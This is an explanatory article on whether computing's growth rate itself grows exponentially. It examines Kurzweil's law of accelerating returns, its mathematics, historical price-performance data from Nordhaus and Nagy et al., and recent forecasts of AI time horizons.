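# Second-order exponential growth: is the growth rate of the world's information processing itself growing exponentially?

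## What does it mean for a growth rate to grow exponentially?

Second-order exponential growth, or double exponential growth, is growth whose rate itself rises exponentially. The idea comes up mostly in discussions of information technology. Computers have become faster and cheaper for decades, and the world's capacity to store and transmit information has grown with them. People usually describe this growth as exponential. The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, first described the pattern in 1965. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) describes it as a long-term trend rather than a law of nature. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, popularized the stronger claim that the exponent of this growth is itself growing exponentially.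 He makes this claim in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*.

Testing that claim takes some definitions that popular writing often blurs.

### Growth rates and doubling times

The growth rate of a quantity y is its proportional increase per unit of time, g(t) = (dy/dt)/y. The doubling time is how long the quantity would take to double at its current growth rate, which is ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g. A quantity that doubles every two years has a continuously compounded growth rate of 0.35 per year, so it grows by about 41 percent each year.

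The words "at its current growth rate" matter because a quantity keeps doubling in the stated time only if the rate stays constant. If the rate is rising, the quantity doubles sooner. Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, gives an accelerating curve that takes 540 years to double from the year 1000, whereas it would take about 750 years if the growth rate stayed at its level in that year. Nielsen concludes that doubling times are suitable only for exponential growth. Most writers on technology are less strict and use shrinking doubling times to describe acceleration, but a single doubling time quoted for an accelerating trend will understate future growth.

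A rising growth rate is also easy to confuse with a rising absolute increase, which every growing exponential has. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every two years gains 1 unit in the first two years and 512 units in the tenth two-year period, but its growth rate is the same in both. In *What Next?* (1999), the computer scientist Jim Gray observed that if storage doubles every 18 months, the next 18 months bring as much new storage as people have built in all of history. This is acceleration in the everyday sense, but it is not evidence that the growth rate is rising.

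People use the word "exponential" in different senses. Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* describes a dispute between Kurzweil and the researcher Ilkka Tuomi, who had criticized claims of exponential trends in computing. Kurzweil replied as though Tuomi had said progress was linear, which he had not, and pointed to how much better computers had become since 1967. Tuomi was using "exponential" in the strict sense of a constant growth rate, while Kurzweil was using it loosely. The strict sense is more useful here, because asking whether growth has been faster than exponential is meaningless without it.

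### Four curves

Four formulas cover most of the debate. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) fitted all of them to historical records of computing, storage and communication. In the table, logarithms are natural, and a, b and c stand for different constants in each row.

| Curve | Formula | Growth rate | On a logarithmic plot |
|---|---|---|---|
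| Exponential | log y = a + bt | b, constant | A straight line |
| Piecewise exponential | log y = a + bt up to a break at time τ, then a + bt + c(t − τ) | b, then b + c | Straight segments with a kink |
| Double exponential | log y = a + exp(b + ct) | c · exp(b + ct) | A line that bends upward for ever |
| Hyperbolic | log y = a − k log(t* − t) | k / (t* − t) | A line that bends up to the vertical at date t* |

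A logarithmic plot gives equal height to equal multiples, so the slope of the line is the growth rate. On ordinary axes, all four curves look much the same, nearly flat for a long time and then nearly vertical, so people see a moment of "explosion" that is not in the formula. Nielsen shows this for the hyperbola. In the simplest case (k = 1), a plot of 1/y is a straight falling line, with no point where anything changes. For the double exponential, the growth rate itself rises in a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale.

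The double exponential and the hyperbola are both superexponential, meaning that their growth rates rise over time. They differ in how the growth rate depends on the size already reached. If it rises in proportion to the logarithm of the size, the result is a double exponential, which gets very large but is finite at every date. If it rises with any positive power of the size, however small, the quantity reaches infinity at a definite date t*, a finite-time singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives both results and shows how narrow the gap between them is. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic formula must fail before t*, though Ord notes that it may describe a long stretch of growth first.

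A quantity can also grow superexponentially when its growth rate rises only linearly. In Ord's example, monthly growth is 10 percent, then 20, then 30, so the quantity grows as exp(0.05t²). Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, a study of 800 years of small arms, call this shape "quadratic exponential" and list it beside Kurzweil's double exponential. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) uses "second-order exponential" for what appears to be the same quadratic shape when describing the growth of telephone subscriptions between 1991 and 2000. The formula therefore identifies the curve more reliably than the label does.

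### A worked example

Suppose a quantity now doubles every two years, a rate of half a doubling per year. If that rate stays constant, the quantity doubles 5 times in ten years, 10 times in twenty and 15 times in thirty.

If the rate itself doubles every ten years, the doubling time falls from two years to one year after a decade, six months after two decades and three months after three. At time t the quantity doubles 0.5 × 2^(t/10) times per year. Adding these doublings up from now to year T gives 7.21 × (2^(T/10) − 1), or about 7.2 doublings in ten years, 21.6 in twenty and 50.5 in thirty. The difference is modest over the first decade, with 148-fold growth compared with 32-fold at a constant rate. Over thirty years, the quantity grows by a factor of about 1.6 quadrillion, compared with about 33,000 at the constant rate.

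Shortening each doubling time by a fixed percentage is different from making the growth rate grow exponentially, although the two sound equivalent. Suppose each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The first takes 2 years, the next 1.8, the next 1.62, and so on. These times form a geometric series that sums to 2 / 0.1 = 20 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period. The growth is hyperbolic, with a singularity at year 20.

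| Years from now | Doublings at a constant rate | Doublings if the rate doubles every 10 years | Doublings if each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 19 | 9.5 | 19.7 | 28.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 21.6 | infinite |
| 30 | 15 | 50.5 | no value |

When each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last, the doubling time falls in a straight line over calendar time and reaches zero, because the cuts come faster and faster. The confusion arises because a fixed percentage cut suggests an exponential. Under double exponential growth, the doubling time halves every ten years and never reaches zero. The percentage saved from one doubling to the next then shrinks. The second doubling takes 11 percent less time than the first, the eleventh about 6 percent less than the tenth, and the fifty-first under 2 percent less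 than the fiftieth. Ord finds the same distinction in feedback loops, where steps that shrink in proportion to 1/n add up to an unlimited time, while steps that shrink by a constant percentage add up to a finite time.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used the rule that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last to predict when AI would outdo the best human programmers. They applied it to the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system can complete at a given success rate (80 percent in their case). They gave this rule a probability of 40 to 45 percent, alongside a plain exponential and a slowing curve. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the formula reaches infinity after 45 months, which is far from the mild acceleration the rule may suggest. The pseudonymous physicist titotal, in *A deep critique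 of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, pointed out that this date does not depend on the starting level, so even a system that began with a time horizon of one nanosecond would reach infinity on the same day. Titotal grants that the formula could still serve as an approximation over a short period, and the forecasters switched to another method once the time horizon passed a threshold. They have since replaced the model.

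### Five things to measure

"The world's information processing" is not one number, and the growth rate of one measure can rise while another's stays flat or falls.

One candidate is the performance of the best machine in existence. Nagy and colleagues keep only the data points that beat all earlier ones. This avoids surveying every device on the market, but it leaves out how many such machines there are and, unless the measure includes cost, what they cost. Price-performance, the computing speed that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys, is closer to what most users care about. It can follow a different trend from technical measures even for the same chips. Rieber notes that processor clock speed stopped rising exponentially in 2004, while computations per dollar stayed on trend for at least the following decade.

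Installed capacity is the total that all existing devices could compute, store or transmit if they ran at full capacity. Actual use is smaller, since many devices sit idle. Studies do not always distinguish the two. *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity* (López and Hilbert, 2012) counts installed capacity for storage and computation, but for communication it counts only the bits that people actually transmit. Its growth rates for computation and communication therefore measure somewhat different things.

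The growth rate of the computing capacity that the world buys each year can rise even when price-performance improves at a constant rate. That capacity equals spending times price-performance, and when two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose price-performance doubles every two years and spending doubles every four. Purchased capacity then grows by 0.75 doublings a year, or one doubling every 16 months. If spending starts doubling every year, capacity grows by 1.5 doublings a year, or one every 8 months. The faster growth could last only as long as spending kept doubling every year.

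Finally, growth can be measured by what the computing achieves, which matters most to people and is the hardest to measure. Gray observed in 1999 that the scientific literature on computing was doubling every five years while the hardware was doubling every 18 months. For AI, the most prominent measure is the time horizon as estimated by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, stress that it is a statistical estimate and not a physical quantity like a transistor count. They reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and found that, among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. So when the time horizon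 grows quickly for a while, the reason may be that this part of the scale is easier.

Whether growth counts as exponential can depend on the choice of scale. Ord points out that chess computers have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating, but Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same progress is exponential when expressed as the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord also warns that a time horizon could go to infinity just because a system had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. Transistors and dollars have natural units, so claims about their growth rates are much firmer than similar claims about capability.

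### Why short records cannot settle it

Even with a good measure, exponential growth and second-order exponential growth are hard to tell apart over a limited period. In the worked example, the growth rate doubles over the first ten years and the quantity grows 148-fold. But on a logarithmic plot, a straight line drawn through the middle of that curve stays within about 25% of it throughout. If the measurements scatter by a factor of two around the trend, even a few dozen will usually be too few to show the bend.

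*Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011) fits the carbon dioxide record from 1959 to 2009 with both an exponential and a curve that goes to infinity in 2132. The two fits are almost indistinguishable and match the data equally well. The fits to the data from 1850 to 1954 are also nearly identical, but there the second curve goes to infinity in 2304.

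AI records are even shorter. Lifland and Jurkovic cited a doubling time for time horizons of 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, compared with 7 months over the whole period since 2019. They took this as a reason to expect superexponential growth, but acknowledged that the 3.5-month figure rested on few data points. But titotal thought the speed-up could just as well have been a blip, or a step up to a faster but constant rate. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted a curve that levels off to the data from METR's original study and found a plateau plausible. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR's plot nevertheless kept rising exponentially up to its last entry in May 2026.

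A longer record helps distinguish a constant growth rate from a rising one, because the gap between them keeps widening. It helps less in distinguishing a double exponential from a hyperbola. In the worked example, those two differ by at most a factor of about 1.6 during the first fifteen years, while the quantity grows more than 9,000-fold, but five years later the hyperbola is infinite. Ord explains that whether growth ends in a singularity depends on the whole future course of the curve, so no finite stretch of measurements can prove or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the formula. Nagy and colleagues had more than a century of data for most of their series, but their estimated singularity dates were still too uncertain to be meaningful.

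## Why might the growth rate keep rising?

Measurements alone seldom show whether computing's growth rate is rising, so the case for a rising rate depends largely on whether there is a good reason to expect one. Kurzweil expects one because of two feedback loops. Better computers help engineers design the next ones, and as computers become better value, people put more resources into improving them.

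Before Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) described computer power as growing "faster than exponential" in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*. By his figures, it doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. Kurzweil presented his "law of accelerating returns" in a 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and gave it equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He had plotted the speed per dollar of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers on a logarithmic scale, and the points curved upward. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2000.

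Kurzweil has described the same history differently at other times. In *Turing's Prophecy*, an essay from about 1995, he wrote that calculators and computers since 1890 make "an essentially straight line" on a logarithmic chart. In 2024, in Bessemer's *AI escape velocity*, he called his updated chart "an absolute straight line". By either description, the growth rate was not rising. Live Forever Club's *The Singularity is Nearer*, a list of points from his 2024 book, gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, longer than the one year he claimed in 2005.

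### The derivation

The fullest version of the argument is in the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. It starts with two quantities. V is the power of computation per unit of cost, in other words price-performance. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

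V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. The growth rate, c₁c₂, is constant, so W and V both grow exponentially. The first feedback loop alone therefore does not make the growth rate rise, although people often treat "technology builds on itself" as a sufficient explanation.

The acceleration comes from a third quantity, N, the resources that people devote to computation. Kurzweil assumes that N grows exponentially and that the gain in knowledge depends on N times V:

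N = c₃ exp(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃ exp(c₄t) · W

Dividing by W gives the growth rate, and integrating that gives W itself:

g(t) = c₁c₂N(t)

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) exp(c₄t)]

This is a double exponential. The growth rate is a constant times N, so the second-order growth comes entirely from the assumption about resources. If resources double every ten years, so does the growth rate. If they rise in a straight line, the growth rate does too, and the result is the quadratic exponential. If they level off, growth becomes plain exponential again.

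For the growth rate to keep rising, the extra resources also have to speed up discovery. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil illustrates the second level of growth with computer chips: each chip doubles in power every year, while the number of chips made also grows exponentially. But these two trends alone would only make total capacity grow at a higher constant rate.

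The 2001 essay starts from the same assumptions but contains an algebraic mistake. Its final formula is V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), which Kurzweil calls a double exponential. Multiplying the exponents gives a multiple of t², so the formula is a quadratic exponential. The 2005 appendix has the correct solution.

Kurzweil also fitted a double exponential to the twentieth-century machines. The growth rate in the fitted curve rises by a factor of 3.4 per century, so it doubles about every 57 years. The curve's doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. This acceleration is milder than his prose suggests, since in his 2001 essay he says that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. In his model the growth rate rises as fast as resources do, so the fitted curve implies that resources grew by only about 1.2 percent a year.

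### Small changes, very different curves

Kurzweil calls it conservative to assume that computing speed (V) is proportional to knowledge (W), because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. For example, a better circuit, a better processor design and a better algorithm each speed up the same computation by some factor. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) had already modelled this multiplication as V = exp(W). If people alone add knowledge at a steady pace, this gives an ordinary Moore's law. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed, V becomes infinite at a definite date. Moravec thought the exponential assumption too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, but he found that V still becomes infinite at a definite date under weaker assumptions, even V = W².

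The appendix models a rising growth rate with the equation dW/dt = W^a. For any a above 1, W reaches infinity in a finite time, which is called a finite-time singularity. If a quantity currently doubles every two years, it would reach infinity in under three years with a = 2, in 29 years with a = 1.1, and in about 290 years with a = 1.01.

Kurzweil rejects hyperbolic growth because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy seem to be finite, and because he says the trends so far match a double exponential. But finite resources would also prevent a double exponential, or even a plain exponential, from continuing forever, and they do not show which curve growth follows before it reaches the limit. His only other reason is the fit to the data, which distinguishes poorly between a double exponential and a hyperbola.

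Kurzweil then derives the double exponential from a network effect, without using N. Bob Metcalfe proposed that the value of a network with n users is proportional to n². Kurzweil thinks this is too high, because the Internet does not become twice as valuable to each user when it doubles in size, and he prefers n log n. He applies the same idea to knowledge, writing dW/dt = W + W ln W, and gives the solution W = exp(e^t).

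That solution is for a slightly different equation, dW/dt = W ln W. Substituting u = ln W into the printed equation gives du/dt = 1 + u, so u = Ce^t − 1 and W = exp(Ce^t − 1), where C depends on the starting point. The error is harmless because this is still a double exponential.

The choice of n log n matters much more, because only one power of the logarithm gives the curve Kurzweil wants. The table leaves out constants.

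| Growth of knowledge | Resulting curve |
|---|---|
| dW/dt = W | Exponential |
| dW/dt = W √(ln W) | Quadratic exponential |
| dW/dt = W ln W | Double exponential |
| dW/dt = W (ln W)² | Finite-time singularity |
| dW/dt = W² (Metcalfe's formula) | Finite-time singularity |

Kurzweil's evidence for the logarithm is that the result resembles the computing record. He has no separate measurement of how knowledge adds to knowledge, so the second derivation adds little support beyond that resemblance.

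### Ideas get harder to find

In Kurzweil's model, doubling the resources doubles the growth rate. Many economic models make the same assumption about researchers, and *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tests it on Moore's law. The paper adds up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divides by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If the growth rate had risen in proportion, transistor density would have been doubling about every six weeks by 2014. The paper takes density to have grown at a steady 35 percent a year throughout.

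By this measure, a given amount of research yielded one eighteenth as much proportional improvement in 2014 as in 1971. The factor depends on which spending is counted, but it is between 8 and 26 for every industry-wide measure tested.

Bloom and colleagues model the growth rate of a technology A as αA^(−β)S, where S is research effort and β measures how quickly further improvement gets harder. Adding the same term to Kurzweil's model changes its growth rate to c₁c₂N · W^(−β). When N grows at the constant rate c₄, this growth rate eventually settles at c₄/β, so any β above zero turns the double exponential into a plain exponential in the long run. For chips, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 0.2, and research effort growing at 7 percent a year then gives 35 percent growth in density. They calculated β from those same two rates, so the match is not independent evidence, but it shows how exponentially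 growing resources can produce a constant growth rate. Growth could still accelerate if better computers increased the research effort itself, as AI that does AI research might.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that the extra effort is unsurprising. Chips had already become about 32 million times denser, and it seems natural that doubling their density again takes 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling did. On this view, economists should not treat exponential growth as the default. That is a fair criticism of how Bloom and colleagues frame their result, but it does not help Kurzweil, whose model requires the default to be faster than exponential.

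A better defense of Kurzweil is that the chip study covers one technology over four decades, whereas his price-performance record covers several technologies over a century. Research might get harder within each technology and become easier again when a new one arrives.

### One technology after another

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. He argues that as one technology matures, money flows into its replacement. Engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer maintain the vacuum, and by about 1960 transistors already had a market in portable radios. He counts integrated circuits as the fifth technology, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. In 2001 he expected flat chips to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace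 them.

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, objects that a chain of S-curves forms part of a larger S-curve, which levels off too. He also points out that an S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential early on, since the matching exponential is only 15 percent higher when the S-curve reaches 13 percent of its ceiling. Modis expected the number of transistors per microprocessor to rise at most eightfold, but it had risen about 30-fold by 2023, from 3.1 billion in Intel's Poulson, the newest processor in his data, to 92 billion in Apple's M3 Max.

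So Modis put the ceiling too low, but new technologies make the growth rate rise only if later ones arrive sooner or improve faster. If each one multiplies performance by the same factor over the same number of years, the long-run trend is a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Kurzweil says the time between major shifts halves every decade, but this describes the acceleration without explaining it.

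There is also some evidence against the idea that new fields restore research productivity. Bloom and colleagues considered whether growth comes mainly from opening up new areas, such as electric power and then semiconductors, in which case research productivity could fall in every area while holding steady overall. But in the United States as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s without a rise in productivity growth. This evidence covers the whole economy, so it bears only indirectly on computing.

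The computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis have a different account of why computing has grown so steadily. Denning and Lewis (2017), in *Exponential Laws of Computing Growth*, argue that growth has to be exponential at three levels at once, because the slowest would hold back the rest:

- **Chips.** For decades engineers could shrink transistors without raising the heat per unit of area, so chips also ran faster. Clock speeds rose from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000. When heat ended this, designers put several processors on each chip.
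- **Systems.** Memory, networks, cooling and software all have to keep up. If a tenth of a program must run in sequence, extra processors can never make it more than ten times faster. Large datasets ease this problem, since each processor can work on its own portion.
- **Markets.** Each user of a technology helps persuade others, so adoption grows exponentially until the market saturates. Companies then need a new technology to move to.

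The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, so Denning and Lewis reason that each generation of chips needs a market at least twice as large as the last. They predict many more years of exponential growth, with no rise in the rate. They think a growing market is needed just to keep up the current pace, whereas in Kurzweil's model the same growth in resources makes the pace increase.

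### Can spending keep growing?

Spending on computing cannot grow faster than the economy forever. If it started at 2 percent of world output and grew seven percentage points a year faster than output, it would equal all of world output after about 56 years.

Kurzweil replies that technology makes the economy grow exponentially too, which in his model is enough to keep the growth rate of computing rising. If spending and the economy both grew at 3 percent a year, that growth rate would still double every 23 years. Even slower growth in spending would be enough to produce his fitted curve. So the size of the economy limits how fast the growth rate of computing can rise, but does not stop it from rising.

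The problem is more serious if ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.2, if the growth of research effort fell from 7 to 3 percent a year, the growth of chip density would eventually fall from 35 to 15 percent a year. Its doubling time would lengthen from two years to more than four and a half.

A much faster-growing economy would relieve the constraint. The economist Arnold Kling, in an essay discussed at Econlib (2005), reasoned that if innovation doubles every decade, productivity growth should too, reaching 7 percent a year in the decade to 2015 and 14 percent in the decade to 2025. But in 2017, Bloom and colleagues described a global slowdown in productivity growth over the previous fifteen years. One commenter at Econlib had anticipated this, noting that patenting had accelerated for decades while productivity growth had changed only slightly.

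### Physical limits

Denning and Lewis cite an estimate that transistors could keep shrinking until about 2036, when quantum effects would stop them. This limit applies to one kind of computer hardware, and Kurzweil's argument allows for other ways of building computers.

The limits on computation in general are much further away. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that, by his models, computing would not approach them this century but would within a couple of centuries. His fitted curve reaches them sooner. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. On Kurzweil's curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing by about 2090. By 2100 it would buy roughly 2 × 10^58 operations per second, which would take some 40,000 tonnes of matter working at the limit. But the curve's value for 2023 is only about 10^16, so Lloyd's limit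 does not constrain growth over the next few decades.

### What the data should look like

These explanations lead to different expectations about price-performance.

| Explanation | Expected record |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's model | Doubling times keep shrinking from one technology to the next, and the growth rate rises in proportion to resources |
| Ideas get harder to find | The growth rate stays constant while research effort multiplies; if effort starts growing faster, the rate climbs to a new level and stays there |
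| A chain of similar S-curves | The growth rate rises and falls within each technology, with no lasting trend |
| S-curves inside a larger S-curve | The growth rate eventually falls, even as new technologies arrive |

Price-performance is a better test than total capacity, which also depends on spending. The exponential and superexponential forecasts differ enough to be tested within a few years. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* extrapolates both from 2023 to 2030. Computing becomes about 10 times cheaper with exponential growth and closer to 1,000 times cheaper with superexponential growth. Kurzweil's fitted curve gives about 260 times over the same period, and its doubling time is already below eleven months by 2025.

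## Did machines improve at a rising rate before 2000?

The price-performance of computers improved faster after the Second World War than before it, and faster still from the mid-1980s. The long historical series broadly agree on this, but they disagree about whether the growth rate rose gradually, as Kurzweil's model requires, or jumped once or twice and otherwise stayed flat or fell.

In his 1999 lecture *What Next?*, Jim Gray plotted computer performance, measured as operations per second times bits per operation, against system price and saw three separate trends. Performance per dollar doubled every 7 years between 1890 and 1960, before transistors. It doubled every 2.3 years with separate transistors, between 1955 and 1985, and every year with large-scale integrated circuits, after 1985. These are growth rates of 10, 30 and 69 percent a year. If each rate applies to the middle of its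 period, the time the growth rate took to double fell from about 28 years to about 18. Growth therefore accelerated much more sharply than in Kurzweil's fitted curve, where the growth rate takes 57 years to double.

Gray's last speed-up may be smaller than it looks. His measure of performance covers only hardware, but elsewhere in the lecture he attributes the yearly doubling to hardware improving by 60 percent a year and software by 40 percent. At 60 percent a year, hardware performance doubles in about 18 months. Gray also drew a constant rate for each period, so his chart shows a piecewise exponential and doesn't show whether the growth rate rose more smoothly.

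### A break in the 1940s

The Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated the growth rate decade by decade in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He collected prices and speeds for 253 devices and expressed each speed as a multiple of that of a person calculating by hand, who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. Price-performance rose about seven-trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006, and nearly all of the gain came after 1945. General computing capability rose perhaps tenfold from skilled clerks to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s. A statistical test put the break in the trend at 1944, although the data could not clearly distinguish that year from the years around it.

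The table gives his estimates of how fast the inflation-adjusted price of computation fell, which is the growth rate of price-performance. The last column gives the growth rate of Kurzweil's double exponential at the midpoint of each period, calculated from its doubling times.

| Period | Growth rate per year, Nordhaus | Doubling time | Growth rate per year, Kurzweil's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 115 years | 17% in 1900, 29% in 1945 |
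| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years | 31% |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years | 35% |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years | 40% |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years | 45% |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years | 51% |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years | 58% |

The growth rate before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It then jumped to 45 percent a year, drifted down for three decades, and jumped again in the mid-1980s. Both jumps are highly significant, while the drop after 1975 is of borderline significance. Nordhaus could not explain the slow period. Growth averaged 64 percent a year after 1980, compared with 37 percent between 1945 and 1980, but the thirty years of decline do not fit a model in which the growth rate rises every year.

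An earlier version of the study, from 2001, found a similar pattern. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), it put average improvement at 55 percent a year since 1940, with less than 30 percent in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80 percent after 1980. AI Impacts reads these as ordinary yearly percentages, whereas the 2007 paper uses continuously compounded rates. The 2007 paper's average of 45 percent since 1945 equals 57 percent in ordinary terms, which is close to the 2001 average.

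Nordhaus's figures also allow a rough check of Kurzweil's assumption that the growth rate rises in proportion to resources. Computers, software and office equipment grew from 0.1 percent of the capital stock in 1945 to 2.3 percent in 2000, a 23-fold rise in their share alone, while the growth rate of price-performance less than doubled. The mismatch was also large before the war. Manufacturers made about 820 calculating machines in the 1880s and 780,000 in the 1910s, yet computation hardly became cheaper. Equipment in use is only a stand-in for the resources in the model, but that can't easily explain such a wide gap. The gap fits better with Bloom and colleagues' finding that progress in chips needed ever more research effort.

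### Six series of record-setters

Nordhaus let the growth rate change only once a decade. Nagy and colleagues instead compared whole curves, using historical data that Koh and Magee had published in 2006. The data cover three tasks, with one measure of performance and one of performance per dollar for each.

| Task | Technologies | Performance | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks | Megabits per cubic centimeter | Megabits per dollar |
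| Transmission | Single, coaxial and optical cables | Kilobits per second | Kilobits per second, per kilometer and dollar |
| Computation | Mechanical calculators, then computers with vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits | MIPS (millions of instructions per second) | MIPS per dollar |

Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to each on a logarithmic scale, which assumes a constant growth rate. Nagy and colleagues examined how the points scattered around those lines and found that the trends were not straight and the errors were not independent.

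To deal with the curvature, they used a formula with a shape parameter, λ (lambda):

log y = (1/λ) · log(1 + λ(α + βt))

As λ approaches zero, this becomes the straight line α + βt, so growth is exponential. Growth is slower than exponential if λ is positive and hyperbolic if λ is negative. Testing whether growth has been exponential therefore means testing whether λ differs from zero.

The doubling time changes by 0.69 × λ years per year. If λ is −0.05, for example, the doubling time shrinks by about 13 days each year, and each doubling takes 3.4 percent less time than the one before.

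The correlated errors matter because they can make a bend in the trend look more certain than it is. If one design is far ahead of its time, the next few record-setters will probably be above the trend too, since they have to beat it. Ordinary regression would count each of them as fresh evidence that the trend had steepened. Nagy and colleagues instead assumed that the correlation between errors fades exponentially as the time between them grows. This fitted better than the three other patterns of correlation they tried.

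With that correction, λ was below zero by a statistically significant amount in all six series. In all six, a separate test also rejected a single exponential in favor of two exponential segments joined at a break. So the growth rates of these records were higher late in the period than early on, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the six results are not independent, because each task appears twice, with and without cost, and many of the same machines and media probably appear in both versions.

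### The double exponential came third

Rejecting a constant growth rate does not show that the rate rose exponentially. Nagy and colleagues scored all four curves from the opening section with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit to the data and penalizes extra parameters. The simple exponential has four parameters, including two that describe the errors. The hyperbola and the double exponential have five, and the two-piece exponential has six. With 20 data points, for example, each additional parameter adds 3 points to the penalty.

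Despite its larger penalty, the two-piece exponential scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, all but transmission speed. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four of the six, which put it third overall. The differences were much too small to settle the order, and Nagy and colleagues accepted that the double exponential might still predict best. So the comparison neither supports Kurzweil's preference for the double exponential over the hyperbola nor refutes the double exponential.

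The two-piece curve's lead is also open to question, because a series that can have one break can have several, and an analyst who picks the segments can support almost any account of the growth. Nagy and colleagues therefore estimated the date of the break from the data. They declined to interpret the dates as technological revolutions, and they expected the two-piece curve to predict poorly because it gives no reason to rule out another break.

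Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) argue more strongly for the hyperbola in a shorter piece from the same year, *The singularity as a phase transition*. They interpret the singularity date as a deadline by which growth must change character, and say that writers on the technological singularity have dismissed hyperbolic growth because those writers take the infinity literally. Their leading example is a hyperbola that Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted to world population in 1960. It fitted history very well and reached infinity on 13 November 2026. By 2011 the trend was already breaking down, mostly because fertility was falling. That supports their interpretation of the singularity date, but it also shows that a hyperbola can fit a long record and then fail well before its deadline.

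Nagy and colleagues also suggest an origin for the λ formula that does not involve computers helping to design computers. Suppose each innovation needs many separate advances and arrives only when the last is complete, so that its arrival date is the latest of many random dates. Under fairly general conditions, such a date can follow only three types of distribution, according to extreme value theory. If costs for independent technologies add up, the unit cost at any time is the negative logarithm of the probability that the innovation has arrived by then. The three distributions then give hyperbolic growth, exponential growth and growth slower than exponential. This explains why the formula might suit technology in general, but it gives no reason to expect a negative λ, so the sign of λ still has to be estimated from the data.

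### How good are the early data?

Claims about acceleration over a century depend heavily on the earliest machines, and their records are poor. Nordhaus gathered information on 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12. Published estimates for early machines differed by as much as a factor of three. Over fifty years, an error of that size changes the annual growth rate by about two percentage points. That is too small relative to the 45 percent growth after the war to cast doubt on the break in the 1940s. But it is large relative to the 0.6 percent growth before it, so the data cannot show whether growth was already speeding up before 1940.

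The series differ by much more than that in the early period. In an extended version of Koh and Magee's data, AI Impacts found growth of about 250-fold over the 48 years before the 1940s, or a doubling every six years. This is close to Gray's seven years, whereas Nordhaus found almost no growth. One possible reason is that Nordhaus tried to include operating costs. A clerk's wages could easily exceed the price of an adding machine, so a cheaper machine would barely reduce the total cost.

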